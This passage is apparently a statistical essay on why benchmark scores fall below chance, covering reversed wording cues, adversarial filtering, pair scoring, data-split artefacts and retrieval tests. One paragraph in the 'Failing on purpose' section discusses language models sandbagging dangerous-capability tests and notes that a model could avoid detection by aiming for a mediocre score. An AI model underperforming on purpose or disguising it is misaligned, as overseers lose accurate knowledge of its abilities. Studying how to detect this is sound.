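The size of this effect depends on the number of candidates. If similarity scores are normally distributed, the formulas in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* give an expected maximum of about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean for 1,000 candidates. The top three average about 3.0. The gap is still substantial in much smaller pools, with an expected maximum of 1.5 standard deviations for 10 candidates and 2.5 for 100. These two figures are half the expected distance between the largest and smallest values, which is given in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026).

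The target is the least similar candidate in a much smaller set, those that share the reference problem's labels. With about three such candidates, the target should be about 0.85 standard deviations below their mean. If these candidates are on average as similar to the reference problem as the rest of the pool, the average distractor would be about 3.85 standard deviations more similar to it than the target is. More than three quarters of that gap comes from how the distractors are chosen, so picking the target at random from the same-label candidates would still leave a strongly reversed cue.

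The figure of 3.85 is a rough estimate, because real similarity scores aren't exactly normal. Contest authors sometimes reuse a setting, as with Bytecity's main road, and a few candidates may be far closer to the reference problem than would be likely under a normal distribution.

### Why the distractors also mislead other retrievers

The selection rule guarantees a gap only for the embedding model used for selection. BM25 was not used, but its scores are correlated with those of any model that responds to wording. Suppose that, across the candidates for one reference problem, the selecting model's scores and another retriever's scores have a correlation of $\rho$, and that both sets of scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A candidate with a selecting score of $x$ then has an expected score of $\rho x$ on the other retriever. This is regression toward the mean, in which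 candidates with extreme scores on one measure tend to have less extreme scores on another.

The gap shrinks from 3.85 to $3.85\rho$. At $\rho = 1$, the other retriever ranks exactly as the selecting model does and gets every question wrong. At $\rho = 0$, the selection doesn't affect it, and it scores 25% if it has no information about the method.

But this calculation predicts much lower scores than the retrievers got. The part of the second retriever's score that is unrelated to the first acts as the noise in the scoring model, and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. With $\rho = 0.5$, the deficit is $1.93/0.87$, or about 2.2 standard deviations, so the predicted score is below 1%, whereas the lowest score in the results is BERT's 5.2%.

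One likely reason is that problems with the same method usually share some wording too, a correlation that AlgoSimBench tries to invert. Selection has to cancel that advantage before it can push scores below chance. Suppose, for illustration, that same-label candidates average one standard deviation above the rest of the pool on both retrievers. The gap becomes $3.85\rho - 1$. BM25's score then implies a correlation of about 0.4 with the selecting model, and BERT's about 0.5, both plausible for systems that all respond to wording. A retriever with a correlation below about 0.26 would score above chance.

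On AlgoSimBench, retrievers that agree more with the selecting model should therefore score lower, apart from differences in how well they represent the method. Someone could check this prediction using the agreement measure from *Beyond Benchmarks* (2024), which compares the texts that two embedding models retrieve for the same query. It divides the number of texts that both models retrieve by the number that either retrieves. If each returns three texts and two are the same, the agreement is 2/4, or 0.5.

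Language models also tend to share their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer substantially more often if both are accurate overall, or if they share a developer or base architecture. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of them.

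These results are evidence that a distractor that misleads one model will often mislead others, but they aren't specifically about wording. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also notes that some wrong answers may be closer to correct than others, so accurate models could agree on them for a good reason. AlgoSimBench's rule against shared labels should make such distractors less common, though it can't exclude a problem with a second, unlabeled solution.

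### Testing whether a score is below chance

For a random guesser on 402 questions with four options each, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{402}} \approx 0.0216,$$

or 2.16 percentage points. About 95% of guessers would score between 20.8% and 29.2%. BM25's 12.7% is 5.7 standard errors below 25%, which rules out guessing. SFR's 21.6% is 1.6 standard errors below, inside the range that guessing would produce.

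The questions reuse problems, so a retriever's errors aren't fully independent, and the effective number of questions may be smaller than 402. But that number would have to fall to about 50 for BM25's score to be within two standard errors of chance, and that much overlap is very unlikely with 903 different problems.

Differences between retrievers need a separate test. BERT got 30 fewer questions right than BM25, a difference of about 3.7 standard errors if the two sets of results were independent. BART got two more right than BM25, which is too small a difference to be meaningful. Since all the retrievers answered the same questions, a better test would compare their answers question by question.

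The same standard applies to scores slightly above 25%. In one experiment, Li and Mooney had seven language models summarise each problem without its story, then gave the summaries to the retrievers. They describe the results as better than random guessing, which is reasonable for BM25 and SFR, which averaged 29.6% and 30.2% across the seven sets of summaries. The other five retrievers averaged between 22.1% and 25.8%, no better than guessing. The scoring model predicts scores near chance if a summary removes most of the surface gap but adds little information about the method, because $\delta$ would then be close to zero.

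### What the rest of the ranking adds

Accuracy only records whether the target came first. Mean reciprocal rank also gives partial credit for lower places: 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and 1/4 for fourth, averaged over all questions. A random ranking of four options has an expected value of

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{4}\right) \approx 0.521.$$

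With four options, a score of 0.5 is slightly below chance. The lowest possible score is 0.25, for a retriever that always ranks the target last.

In the first version of their paper, Li and Mooney reported values of 0.404 for CodeBERT, 0.407 for BERT, 0.456 for BM25 and 0.510 for SFR. The standard error for a random ranking is about 0.015, so BM25 is more than four standard errors below chance, while SFR is again compatible with guessing. The conclusions are the same on this measure as for accuracy.

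Mean reciprocal rank also reflects where BERT places the target when it doesn't rank it first, which accuracy doesn't measure. A scoring model with three equally strong distractors and BERT's accuracy of 5.2% would rank the target last about 60% of the time, giving a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.34. BERT's is 0.41. When BERT doesn't rank the target first, the target's average reciprocal rank is 0.37, close to the 0.36 expected if it were equally likely to be second, third or fourth.

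The three distractors probably aren't equally strong. A pattern like BERT's would arise if one distractor in each question were very close to the reference problem and usually ranked first, while the other two were about as similar to it as the target is. That fits a collection in which a few problems reuse almost the same story. Confirming this would require the full rankings rather than the published averages. If this is right, most of the fall below chance comes from one distractor per question, and the other two affect BERT much less than the selection rule suggests.

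### A reversed colour cue in image classification

Nobody knows the true strength of the wording cue in AlgoSimBench. In a well-known image experiment, the researchers set the strength of the cue themselves, so it is possible to compare the resulting scores with the expected ones. Arjovsky and colleagues, in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), built the test, called Colored MNIST, from a standard collection of handwritten digits:

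1. They labeled the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other.
2. They switched the label of a random 25% of the images, so that a perfect reader of digits would be right only 75% of the time.
3. They coloured every image red or green. The colour matched the label for 80% of the images in one training set and 90% in another, but for only 10% in the test set.

A neural network trained in the ordinary way, to minimise errors on the training images, scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% on the test, where chance is 50% because there are two classes. A network that used only colour would have scored 10% on the test, and one that used the digit's shape on about 11% of the images and colour on the rest would have scored about 17%.

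*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) replaces the images with two bits, one for shape and one for colour. In this version, the ordinary predictor always follows colour, so its accuracy equals the share of test cases in which colour still matches the label. When the colour cue flips, the predictor is wrong 90% of the time.

The colour cue causes the drop in accuracy, since a network that saw the same images in grey scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% on the test. Arjovsky and colleagues also tried a training method that penalises a network for using features whose relationship to the label varies between training sets. Colour is one such feature, because it predicted the label correctly 80% of the time in one set and 90% in the other. The network trained this way scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% on the test, so it lost some training accuracy but avoided most of the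 drop on the test.

The network in Colored MNIST learned its cue from labelled examples of the task, whereas the retrievers in AlgoSimBench had no such examples and already tended to favour similar wording. In both cases, following the cue was sensible until the designers reversed it. On the Colored MNIST training images, colour predicted the label correctly about 85% of the time and shape only 75%, so following colour was the most accurate simple rule available.

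## Other test designs that produce scores below chance

A reversed cue is only one possible cause of a score below chance. The score can also result from how researchers chose the questions, the scoring rule, the split between training and test data, or a test-taker who is trying to fail.

### Keeping only the questions that a model got wrong

In model-based filtering, researchers collect a large pool of questions, run one or more models on it and keep the questions those models get wrong. The filtering models then score close to zero on the remaining questions, however well they did on the full pool.

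Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, did this with 7,787 multiple-choice science questions from school tests, mostly for children aged 8 to 13. Their benchmark is called ARC, and they filtered it with two simple programs. One is a retrieval solver. It joins the question to each option in turn, searches a large collection of web text, and picks the option for which the search engine finds the best-matching sentence. The other is a word-association solver, which uses pointwise mutual information:

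$$\ln \frac{P_{xy}}{P_x P_y}$$

The solver measures how strongly two phrases are associated using the ratio of the chance of finding them within ten words of each other to what that chance would be if they were unrelated. It picks the option whose phrases have the highest average association with the phrases in the question.

Both solvers can answer a question about which property of air a barometer measures, because many web pages mention barometers and air pressure together. They fail on a question about which property of a mineral a person can determine just by looking at it. The answer is luster, but "mineral" occurs unusually often near "hardness", one of the wrong options. Clark and colleagues put the barometer question in an Easy Set and the mineral question in a Challenge Set of 2,590 questions that both solvers got wrong.

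The table gives scores on the test portions of the two sets (1,172 and 2,376 questions). The last column combines the two sets to show how the solvers did before the filtering.

| Solver | Challenge Set | Easy Set | Combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Retrieval, original text collection | 1.0% | 74.5% | 50.2% |
| Word association | 2.0% | 77.8% | 52.8% |
| Retrieval, different text collection | 20.3% | 62.6% | 48.6% |
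| Random guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

The two filtering solvers were right about half the time on the full test, twice the chance level. They would score zero on the Challenge Set if Clark and colleagues had not given partial credit when a solver tied the right option with others for first place.

The third row shows results for the same retrieval program searching a different collection, 14 million science sentences. Clark and colleagues call its Challenge score similar to random guessing, if slightly lower, and suspect that some distractors were attractive in both collections. With 1,172 questions, 20.3% is 3.7 standard errors below chance, too large a gap to attribute to sampling error. Partial agreement with the filter is enough to produce it. A system that gives the same answer as the filter on 60% of the questions and is right on half of the others will score 20% on the filtered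 set, because every answer it shares with the filter is wrong. A random guesser still scores 25%, since its answers are independent of the filter's.

Filtering with a program that follows a single cue reverses that cue. On the Challenge Set, the option with the strongest word association is almost always wrong. When the filter is a large neural network, nobody knows which cues the filtering has reversed, and some questions remain only because they are ambiguous or have a mistake in the answer key. If filtering caused the low scores, the filtering models and their close relatives should do worst, and they should score higher on the questions that the researchers discarded. The retrieval program's score rose from 1% to 20% when only its text collection changed.

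AlgoSimBench is a borderline case. Its selection rule should lower one embedding model's scores, as Clark and colleagues' filter lowered their solvers' scores. But Li and Mooney based their selection on a known feature, textual similarity, and programs that weren't used in the selection, such as BM25, also score low.

None of the systems that Clark and colleagues tried in 2018 did significantly better than guessing on the Challenge Set. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 96.3%. Researchers still use the set to test smaller open models, as in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026).

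*TruthfulQA* (2021) is a benchmark of questions designed to elicit common human falsehoods from models. It reports results separately for 437 questions that were filtered against GPT-3 and 380 that were not, so readers can check whether a model scores poorly only on questions selected against that model or a related one.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) has 2,500 questions by subject experts in dozens of fields. The organisers tested submissions on leading models of the time and rejected those that the models could answer, which partly explains the low scores at its release. Those scores were not necessarily below chance, however. According to *ReThinker* (2026), 24% of the text-only questions are multiple-choice and 76% need a short typed answer, which a guesser would almost never get right. If the multiple-choice questions have five options each, the chance level is about 0.24 × 0.2, or 5%,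 which is much lower than on ARC.

Scores on the exam have since risen substantially. *ReThinker* reports about 25% for Grok 4, a model from July 2025, and Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro that November. Models have improved a great deal in the year since, so the best current scores are probably well above 37.5%.

### Whether filtering is fair to the filtering model

If a filter hurts its own relatives most, a filtered benchmark may rank models unfairly. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested this by using 18 language models both as filters and as test-takers. Their filtering method, AFLite, works as follows:

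1. The filtering model, after some training on the task, turns each question into a vector.
2. Researchers train many simple classifiers on random subsets of the training vectors.
3. They remove every test question that more than a set share of the classifiers get right, and repeat until a round removes few questions.

One of Phang and colleagues' four datasets was MNLI, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Chance is about 33%. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full test. After the team filtered it with the strongest model, none scored above 45%.

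A model almost always fell several places in the ranking when it had served as the filter, except for the weakest models, which had no room to fall. No model rose. The order of the other models also varied with the choice of filter. Five crowdworkers had labelled each pair of sentences, and the stronger the filter, the less they agreed about the pairs that were left. After strong filtering, comparisons between models therefore depend heavily on questions whose official answer is doubtful.

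Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern in ANLI, a dataset of questions that people wrote while testing them against a model, looking for ones it would get wrong. In the second and third rounds of writing, that model was RoBERTa-large. When Phang and colleagues trained their own copy of RoBERTa-large on other data, it scored markedly below chance on both rounds, while most other models scored near chance and the largest scored above it. Questions chosen because one model gets them wrong can therefore also put another model at a disadvantage if both were trained from the same starting network.

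On three of the four datasets, the weakest models did slightly better when the filter was stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that a weak filter removes the questions that simple rules of thumb get right and leaves those with reversed cues, where the same rules give the wrong answer, so weak models score below chance. A stronger filter can also answer many of the questions with reversed cues, so it removes those too.

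Some of these concerns have reasonable replies, several of which Phang and colleagues raise themselves. Unstable rankings are expected when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%, because a handful of questions can reorder the models. This instability reflects a loss of precision, not a bias against any particular model. On the two datasets about everyday common sense, where scores stayed further above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher after filtering. Questions that divide people can also be informative if the test asks models to predict how opinions split, though scoring against a single official answer discards that information. Researchers could filter with several models to spread the disadvantage, but this would cost more and would still favour contested questions.

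These replies seem adequate for the unstable rankings, but they don't remove the systematic penalty on the filtering model. Phang and colleagues advise against using that model's score to measure how hard the benchmark is.

### All-or-nothing scoring of pairs

Some tests give credit only when a system gets both questions in a related pair right. A system can then score far below chance even if it gets at least half of the individual questions right.

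*NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) uses this design to test whether search systems notice negation. It has 2,556 pairs of passages that are nearly identical but differ in a negation. In one pair about nickel coins, the first passage says that stainless steel replaced nickel except in the United States and Canada, and the second says that it did so throughout those countries and elsewhere in the Americas. For each passage, crowdworkers wrote a query that only that passage answers. A system gets credit for a pair only if it ranks the right passage first for both queries.

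A random ranker gets each query right half the time, so its expected score is 1/2 × 1/2, or 25%. But a system that ignores the negation tends to prefer the same passage for both queries, which makes it right once and wrong once, for no credit. Suppose that a system has no information about the negation and prefers the same passage on a share $t$ of the pairs. On the other pairs it switches, and half of the switches go the right way, so its expected score is

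$$\frac{1 - t}{2}.$$

When $t$ is 1/2, as for a random ranker, this gives 25%. Bi-encoders, which embed the query and the passages separately, scored about 7% to 11%. A system that could not interpret the negation and preferred the same passage for both queries on 86% of the pairs would score 7%. Its accuracy on single queries would still be 50%.

Scoring each query separately shows whether all-or-nothing scoring caused a below-chance result. All-or-nothing scoring leaves single-query accuracy at chance, while a reversed cue pushes it below chance. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain the AlgoSimBench results, because Li and Mooney score every question separately.

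If a system gets both queries right on a share $s$ of the pairs and both wrong on a share $w$, its single-query accuracy is $1/2 + (s - w)/2$. If $w$ stays the same, the gain on pairs should be twice the gain on single queries. *NSFL* (2026), which presents a way to add logical operators to embeddings, reports gains of 7 to 10.5 percentage points on single queries and 19 to 25 on pairs. The pair gains are more than double the single-query gains, so $w$ probably rose by a few points too. This fits the method, which scores a passage $d$ for the negated query $q_2$ as $2S(q_2, d) - S(q_1, d)$, where $q_1$ is the other query in the pair, and so amplifies the effect of the changed word whether or not that effect is in the right direction. The method also needs both versions of the query, which people using a search engine don't normally supply.

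The lowest score in *NevIR* is 2%, from TF-IDF, partly because Weller and colleagues didn't let the crowdworkers use a word in a query if it appeared in only one of the two passages. A program that matches words will therefore usually find the same query words in both passages, so its ranking depends mostly on differences such as length, which favour the same passage whatever the query.

Newer systems do much better, but mostly when they read the query and the passages together. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the original results and tested more recent models. Given both passages in a prompt, o3-mini got 77.3% of the pairs right and GPT-4o got 70.1%. The best embedding model, GritLM-7B, scored 39.0%, and OpenAI's larger embedding model scored 22.6%, still slightly below chance.

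### Winoground and test-time matching

The scoring rule has caused more disagreement in tests of image understanding. *Winoground* (2022) has 400 items, each with two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "people fall on the leaves" and "the leaves fall on people". A model gives every combination of image and caption a score, and three measures use these scores:

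- The text score gives credit if each image scores higher with its own caption than with the other one.
- The image score gives credit if each caption scores higher with its own image than with the other one.
- The group score gives credit only if both of these conditions hold.

*Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) swaps the names of the first two measures, which is worth knowing when comparing results.

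Let $s_{ij}$ be the score of image $i$ with caption $j$, where $s_{00}$ and $s_{11}$ belong to the correct combinations. The group score requires $s_{00}$ and $s_{11}$ to be the two highest of the four scores. There are six possible top pairs, all equally likely for a random scorer, so chance is 1/6, or 16.7%. Chance is 25% for each of the text and image scores.

In *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025), CLIP, a widely used model that embeds images and captions separately, has a text score of 31.3%, an image score of 11.0% and a group score of 8.8%. So it is above chance at choosing captions and well below chance at choosing images. An invented example shows how both can happen at once:

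| | Caption 0 | Caption 1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Image 0 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Image 1 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Each image scores slightly higher with its own caption, so the model passes the text score. But image 0 scores higher than image 1 with both captions, perhaps because it is a clearer picture of people and leaves. The model therefore matches caption 1 to the wrong image and fails the image and group scores. The gap between the images (0.04 on average) is larger than the effect of word order.

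Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argue that the group score hides ability in cases like this. They propose giving credit whenever the correct pairing has the higher total, so that

$$s_{00} + s_{11} > s_{01} + s_{10}.$$

In the example, the totals are 0.56 and 0.54, so the model passes. Under this rule, the score of SigLIP-B16, a model similar to CLIP, rises from 10.3% to 67.0%, and GPT-4.1's rises from 69.8% to 91.4%. The estimated human score is 85.5%. Zhu and colleagues also point out that briefly training a model on the pairings it has chosen turns correct pairings into correct group scores, without labels. They raised SigLIP-B16's score to 72.5% by repeating this training, starting with the pairings in which the model was most confident.

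But the new rule also raises chance from 16.7% to 50%, because there are only two possible pairings. A random scorer would gain 33 points from the change, compared with 57 for SigLIP-B16.

Anudeep and Poddar (2026), in *Where Compositionality Hides*, separate the effect of the scoring rule from the model's choice of captions. They remove the part of each image's vector that lies along the average of the two caption vectors. They prove that this never changes which caption scores higher for an image, but it removes the advantage of an image that fits the shared content better. The group score then always equals the original text score. For one version of CLIP, the group score rose from 9% to 31%. In 60% of this model's failures on the image score, the correct pairing had the higher total similarity, but the difference in how well the two images fit the shared content outweighed it.

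The last column below shows how far this CLIP model gets from chance towards a perfect score under each rule.

| Scoring rule | Chance | Score | Progress from chance to 100% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Group score | 16.7% | 9.0% | −9% |
| Group score after the correction | 25.0% | 31.0% | 8% |
| Best total pairing | 50.0% | 64.5% | 29% |

Zhu and colleagues are right that the group score hides some information the model has about word order, since 64.5% on 400 items is almost six standard errors above 50%. But the model has only a modest amount of this information, and the jump from 9% to 64.5% greatly exaggerates it.

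The matching rule also helps the model by building in the fact that each caption belongs to exactly one of two known images. Zhu and colleagues tried removing this help by matching all 800 images to all 800 captions at once, and SigLIP-B16 got 44.4% of the images right. This is far better than random assignment, but it is little evidence that the model understands word order, because a model that always found the right pair of captions and then chose between them at random would get 50%.

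The human estimate of 85.5% uses the original group score, so it isn't directly comparable with GPT-4.1's 91.4% under the matching rule. Any item that passes under the group score also passes under the matching rule, so people would score at least 85.5% there, and perhaps considerably more. GPT-4.1 may or may not score higher than people under the same rule.

### Matched data split between training and test

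A trained classifier can score below chance because of how researchers divide their data. This problem is familiar in brain imaging, where researchers train a classifier to tell from scans which of two conditions a person was in. They usually split the data into parts, train on all but one, test on the remaining one, and repeat until they have tested on every part. If the classifier does better than chance, they conclude that the scans contain information about the condition.

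Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017), in *The Same Analysis Approach*, give an example with four scanning runs. Each run includes conditions A and B once. The researcher puts A first in two runs and B first in the other two, a standard precaution against effects of order. Suppose the condition has no effect on the brain at all, and the measurement is always 10 for whichever condition comes first and 20 for the second:

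| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Condition A | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Condition B | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Both conditions average 15, so an ordinary statistical test correctly finds no difference. If a researcher holds out run 1 and trains a classifier on runs 2 to 4, where A averages 16.7 and B averages 13.3, the classifier learns that high values mean A. In run 1 the high value belongs to B, so the classifier gets both measurements wrong. The same thing happens whichever run the researcher holds out, so accuracy is 0%, compared with 50% for chance.

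This happens because the data are balanced as a whole, so if the training part leans one way, the held-out part has to lean the other way. An even simpler case has five examples of A, five of B and a classifier that always predicts the more common class in its training data. Holding out an A leaves four As and five Bs, so the classifier predicts B. The reverse happens when a B is held out, so the classifier is wrong every time.

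Görgen and colleagues say that adding more people or more runs isn't a simple remedy, although many more measurements per run would help. They recommend running the same analysis on the features of the design itself. In this example, a researcher would feed in the order of the trials instead of the brain data. The expected accuracy is 50%, so a result of 0% would expose the problem. Holding out runs 1 and 3 together would solve it here, because both conditions then average 15 in the training data.

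Correcting for a nuisance variable can also push scores below chance. In *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) tried to predict people's gender from brain scans while controlling for brain size. When they removed the effect of brain size from the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets, accuracy was too low, and in some realistic simulations it fell significantly below chance. The bias disappeared when they fitted the correction on only the training data in each split.

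Text datasets can contain the same mistake. If two nearly identical sentences have opposite labels, and one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training sentence will get the test sentence wrong. Designers can avoid this by keeping both sentences in the same set.

This cause affects only systems that have learned from part of the same dataset, and it goes away when researchers test them on new, independently collected data. It doesn't apply to the retrievers in AlgoSimBench, which had no training on the benchmark's questions.

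### Failing on purpose

People sometimes exaggerate memory problems, for example to support an injury claim, and psychologists use forced-choice tests to detect this. In a typical test, a person sees 50 pictures, then sees each one again next to a new picture and has to say which of the two they saw before. Someone with no memory of the pictures should get about 25 right by guessing, and would get 15 or fewer only about once in 300 attempts. A score that low therefore suggests that the person recognised the right pictures and avoided them.

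A score below chance suggests faking, but a higher score doesn't rule it out. Someone who fakes more carefully and misses a third of the pictures will score well above chance. The inference also assumes that no cue favors the wrong answers. If the new pictures happened to look more familiar than the old ones, an honest person relying on a vague sense of familiarity could also score below chance.

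Researchers have applied the same idea to language models, which might deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, a behaviour known as sandbagging. A model that scores far below chance on well-designed multiple-choice questions probably has information about the right answers. Researchers can distinguish sandbagging from a reversed cue by changing what they tell the model about the test's purpose while keeping the questions the same. The score should change if it depends on the consequences of doing well, but stay about the same if it depends on the wording of the questions. Like people, a capable model could avoid detection by aiming for a mediocre score instead of a very low one.

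## Reversed similarity in search over large collections

AlgoSimBench gives a system four options, but someone looking for a solved problem that resembles a new one has to search a whole archive. To test for a reversed cue in that setting, designers add the target to a large collection along with near misses, which are worded almost identically to the query but ask for something different. The usual measure is Hit@k, the share of queries whose target is among the first k results.

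### Three disguises and a near miss

Wen and colleagues built a test of this kind, MathNet-Retrieve, from about 15,000 olympiad problems. For each problem, the language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote three increasingly disguised equivalent versions and about three near misses. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 then checked the pairs, and the team kept those on which both models agreed.

One of their examples starts from a problem on the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad. It asks for every positive integer $n$ with this property: whenever $d$ divides $n$, the number $d+1$ either divides $n$ or is prime. The variants are:

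- Easy: the same sentence with new letters and the two conditions swapped.
- Medium: the same conditions in other terms, so that a prime becomes a number with "exactly two divisors".
- Hard: a theatre manager arranges $n$ seats in a grid. Adding one to any row length that works gives either a prime or another row length that works.
- Near miss: the original sentence with small changes. It now concerns each $d$ whose square divides $n+1$, and $d-1$ must divide $n$ or $d+1$ must be prime.

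The original has four solutions (1, 2, 4 and 12), while the near miss has infinitely many. If no square larger than 1 divides $n+1$, then $n$ is a solution to the near miss, because the only $d$ to check is 1, and 1 + 1 is prime.

The retriever gets the original problem as its query and ranks a collection of 117,088 problems that includes the variants of every test problem. The table shows Hit@1 and Hit@10 for four of the retrievers that Wen and colleagues tested.

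| Retriever | Easy, first | Easy, top 10 | Medium, first | Medium, top 10 | Hard, first | Hard, top 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini-embedding-001 | 11.36% | 96.93% | 2.46% | 91.63% | 0.01% | 53.67% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 14.76% | 92.13% | 2.91% | 87.22% | 0.01% | 36.87% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 6.79% | 86.93% | 1.63% | 81.88% | 0.00% | 15.60% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 6.75% | 91.07% | 1.26% | 65.52% | 0.00% | 5.73% |

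At the hard level, 0.01% of 15,000 queries is one or two.

Rashid and Kellis (2026), in *Retrieved but not ranked*, repeated the test on 500 of the queries with the same Gemini model and the larger Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Neither model ever ranked the hard version first. At the easy level, the right answer was in the top ten (Hit@10) for 97.6% of queries with Gemini and 95.2% with Qwen. At the hard level, these figures were 55.4% and 21.0%. The abstract's claim that the right answer is nearly always in the top ten is therefore true only at the easy level.

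In one of their queries, the task is to find every positive integer $n$ for which

$$\sqrt{x-1} + \sqrt{x-2} + \dots + \sqrt{x-n} < x$$

holds for all real $x \ge n$. The first result was the same text with the inequality reversed, at a cosine similarity of 0.860. That version is almost trivial. The left side is less than $n\sqrt{x}$, which is less than $x$ once $x$ exceeds $n^2$, so no $n$ works. A near miss with a product instead of a sum came second. The medium version came third and the easy version fourth, at 0.821. A near miss with cube roots was fifth, and the next five results were unrelated problems, so the hard version was not in the top ten at all.

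In 95.2% to 99.8% of the misses, depending on the retriever and level, the first result shared more of the query's wording than the target did. Much of this follows from the design, so it is not strong evidence that the retrievers favor similar wording. The near misses copy the query and the hard version avoids its wording, so at the hard level almost any wrong result from the same group of variants would be closer to the query in wording than the target is.

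### Correct answers that count as errors

The three levels use the same collection and differ only in the target. When the hard version is the target, ranking the easy or medium version first counts as an error, even though both are just as equivalent to the query. A perfect judge of equivalence would rate the theatre story and the version with new letters equally. If it broke ties at random, it would score 33% at each level.

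Rashid and Kellis give enough detail to work out what came first in their 500 queries:

| First result | Gemini | Qwen |
|---|---:|---:|
| Near miss of the query | 420 | 446 |
| Easy version | 61 | 43 |
| Medium version | 13 | 7 |
| Hard version | 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated problem | 6 | 4 |

Gemini therefore ranked an equivalent problem first for 74 queries, or 14.8%, and Qwen for 50, or 10.0%. All of these count as misses at the hard level. Only one problem can come first for each query, so adding the rates for the three levels in Wen and colleagues' larger sample gives the share of queries for which an equivalent came first. That share is 13.8% with Gemini and 17.7% with the smaller Qwen model. Wen and colleagues average the three levels, which gives 4.6% and 5.9%. This average can never exceed 33.3%, and it understates how often the retrievers rank an equivalent first by a factor of about three.

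The zero at the hard level is therefore partly a result of the scoring, but removing the easy and medium versions from the collection wouldn't raise the score much. The hard version could then come first only if it was already in the top three. It was in the top five for 10.0% of the 500 queries with Gemini and 2.8% with Qwen, so Hit@1 after the removal could be no higher than that.

At the hard level, the models also rank unrelated problems, not just near misses, above the hard version. At most about five variants of the same problem can rank above it, so when it falls outside the top ten, at least about five unrelated problems must have ranked above it too. This happened for 45% of the queries with Gemini and 79% with Qwen.

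### What chance means in a ranking

A retriever that ranked the 117,088 problems at random would put the target first about 0.0009% of the time. Even a Hit@1 of 0.01% is therefore roughly ten times chance. A random ranking would be expected to score zero on 500 queries, so chance is too low for any score to be detectably below it.

A more useful comparison is with random choice among the query's variants, because both retrievers nearly always rank one of these first (494 times out of 500 for Gemini and 496 for Qwen). They then have to choose the right variant, much as a system chooses among AlgoSimBench's options. With three equivalents and three near misses, random choice would find any particular version 16.7% of the time and some equivalent 50% of the time.

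The retrievers score below chance in MathNet-Retrieve, but only relative to a random choice among a problem's own variants. At the easy level, Gemini scores 12.2% and Qwen 8.6%, which are 2.7 and 4.8 standard errors below the chance rate of 16.7%. For finding any equivalent, their scores of 14.8% and 10.0% are far below the chance rate of 50%. If the hard version competed only with three near misses, chance would be 25%, well above the upper limits of 10.0% and 2.8%. These comparisons are approximate because some problems may not have exactly three near misses.

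The same rate is useful for a test of code search. In *ExecRetrieval*, Kapoor and Khan (2026) wrote descriptions of 939 programming tasks and paired each with one correct Python program and up to four copies of it, each with a single bug. Every search covers all 4,694 programs. The best of 24 systems, Gemini Embedding 2, ranked a correct program in the top ten for every query but first for only 33.1%. For each of the four leading systems, at least 91.5% of the wrong first results were the task's own buggy copies.

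The 33.1% score is above the 20% expected from choosing at random among the five programs. Qwen3-Embedding-8B ranked the correct program above all its buggy copies for 21.6% of the tasks, about what a retriever that couldn't detect the bugs would score.

The two tests build their near misses from different texts. Kapoor and Khan edited the target, so the right and wrong programs match the query's wording about equally well, and a retriever that ranks by wording should score near 20%. MathNet's near misses are edits of the query itself, so they match its wording more closely than the target does, and the same retriever should score below the guessing rate.

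### Household tasks with different objects

Rashid and Kellis ran a second test on records of an AI agent doing chores in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of a household. Each record, called a trajectory, contains an instruction, such as to put a remote control on a sofa, followed by the agent's steps. The data come mainly from *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents* (Krishnan, 2025), which found that embeddings retrieve the right procedure well when the objects are familiar and considerably worse when they are new.

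The collection has 336 trajectories of six types, such as moving an object or heating it before moving it. There are 118 queries. Rashid and Kellis used three definitions of a correct result, all of which require the same type of task as the query. The strictest also requires a different object and a different receptacle (the place where the object ends up). They calculated chance for each query from the number of trajectories that qualify, then averaged across queries. MiniLM is the small embedding model that Krishnan used.

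| What must differ from the query | Chance | Qwen | Gemini | MiniLM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Object | 15.3% | 17.8% | 15.3% | 9.3% |
| Object and receptacle | 14.1% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 6.8% |
| Nothing | 16.9% | 75.4% | 74.6% | 50.0% |

Rashid and Kellis conclude from the middle row that all three retrievers are below chance and that wording steers them away from structural matches. With 118 queries, the standard error at 14.1% is 3.2 percentage points. Qwen's score is one standard error below chance, and a random ranking would score at least that low about one time in five. Gemini's score is 1.7 standard errors below chance, and MiniLM's is 2.3. Only MiniLM's result is reasonably clear, and it is less convincing because it is one of three comparisons.

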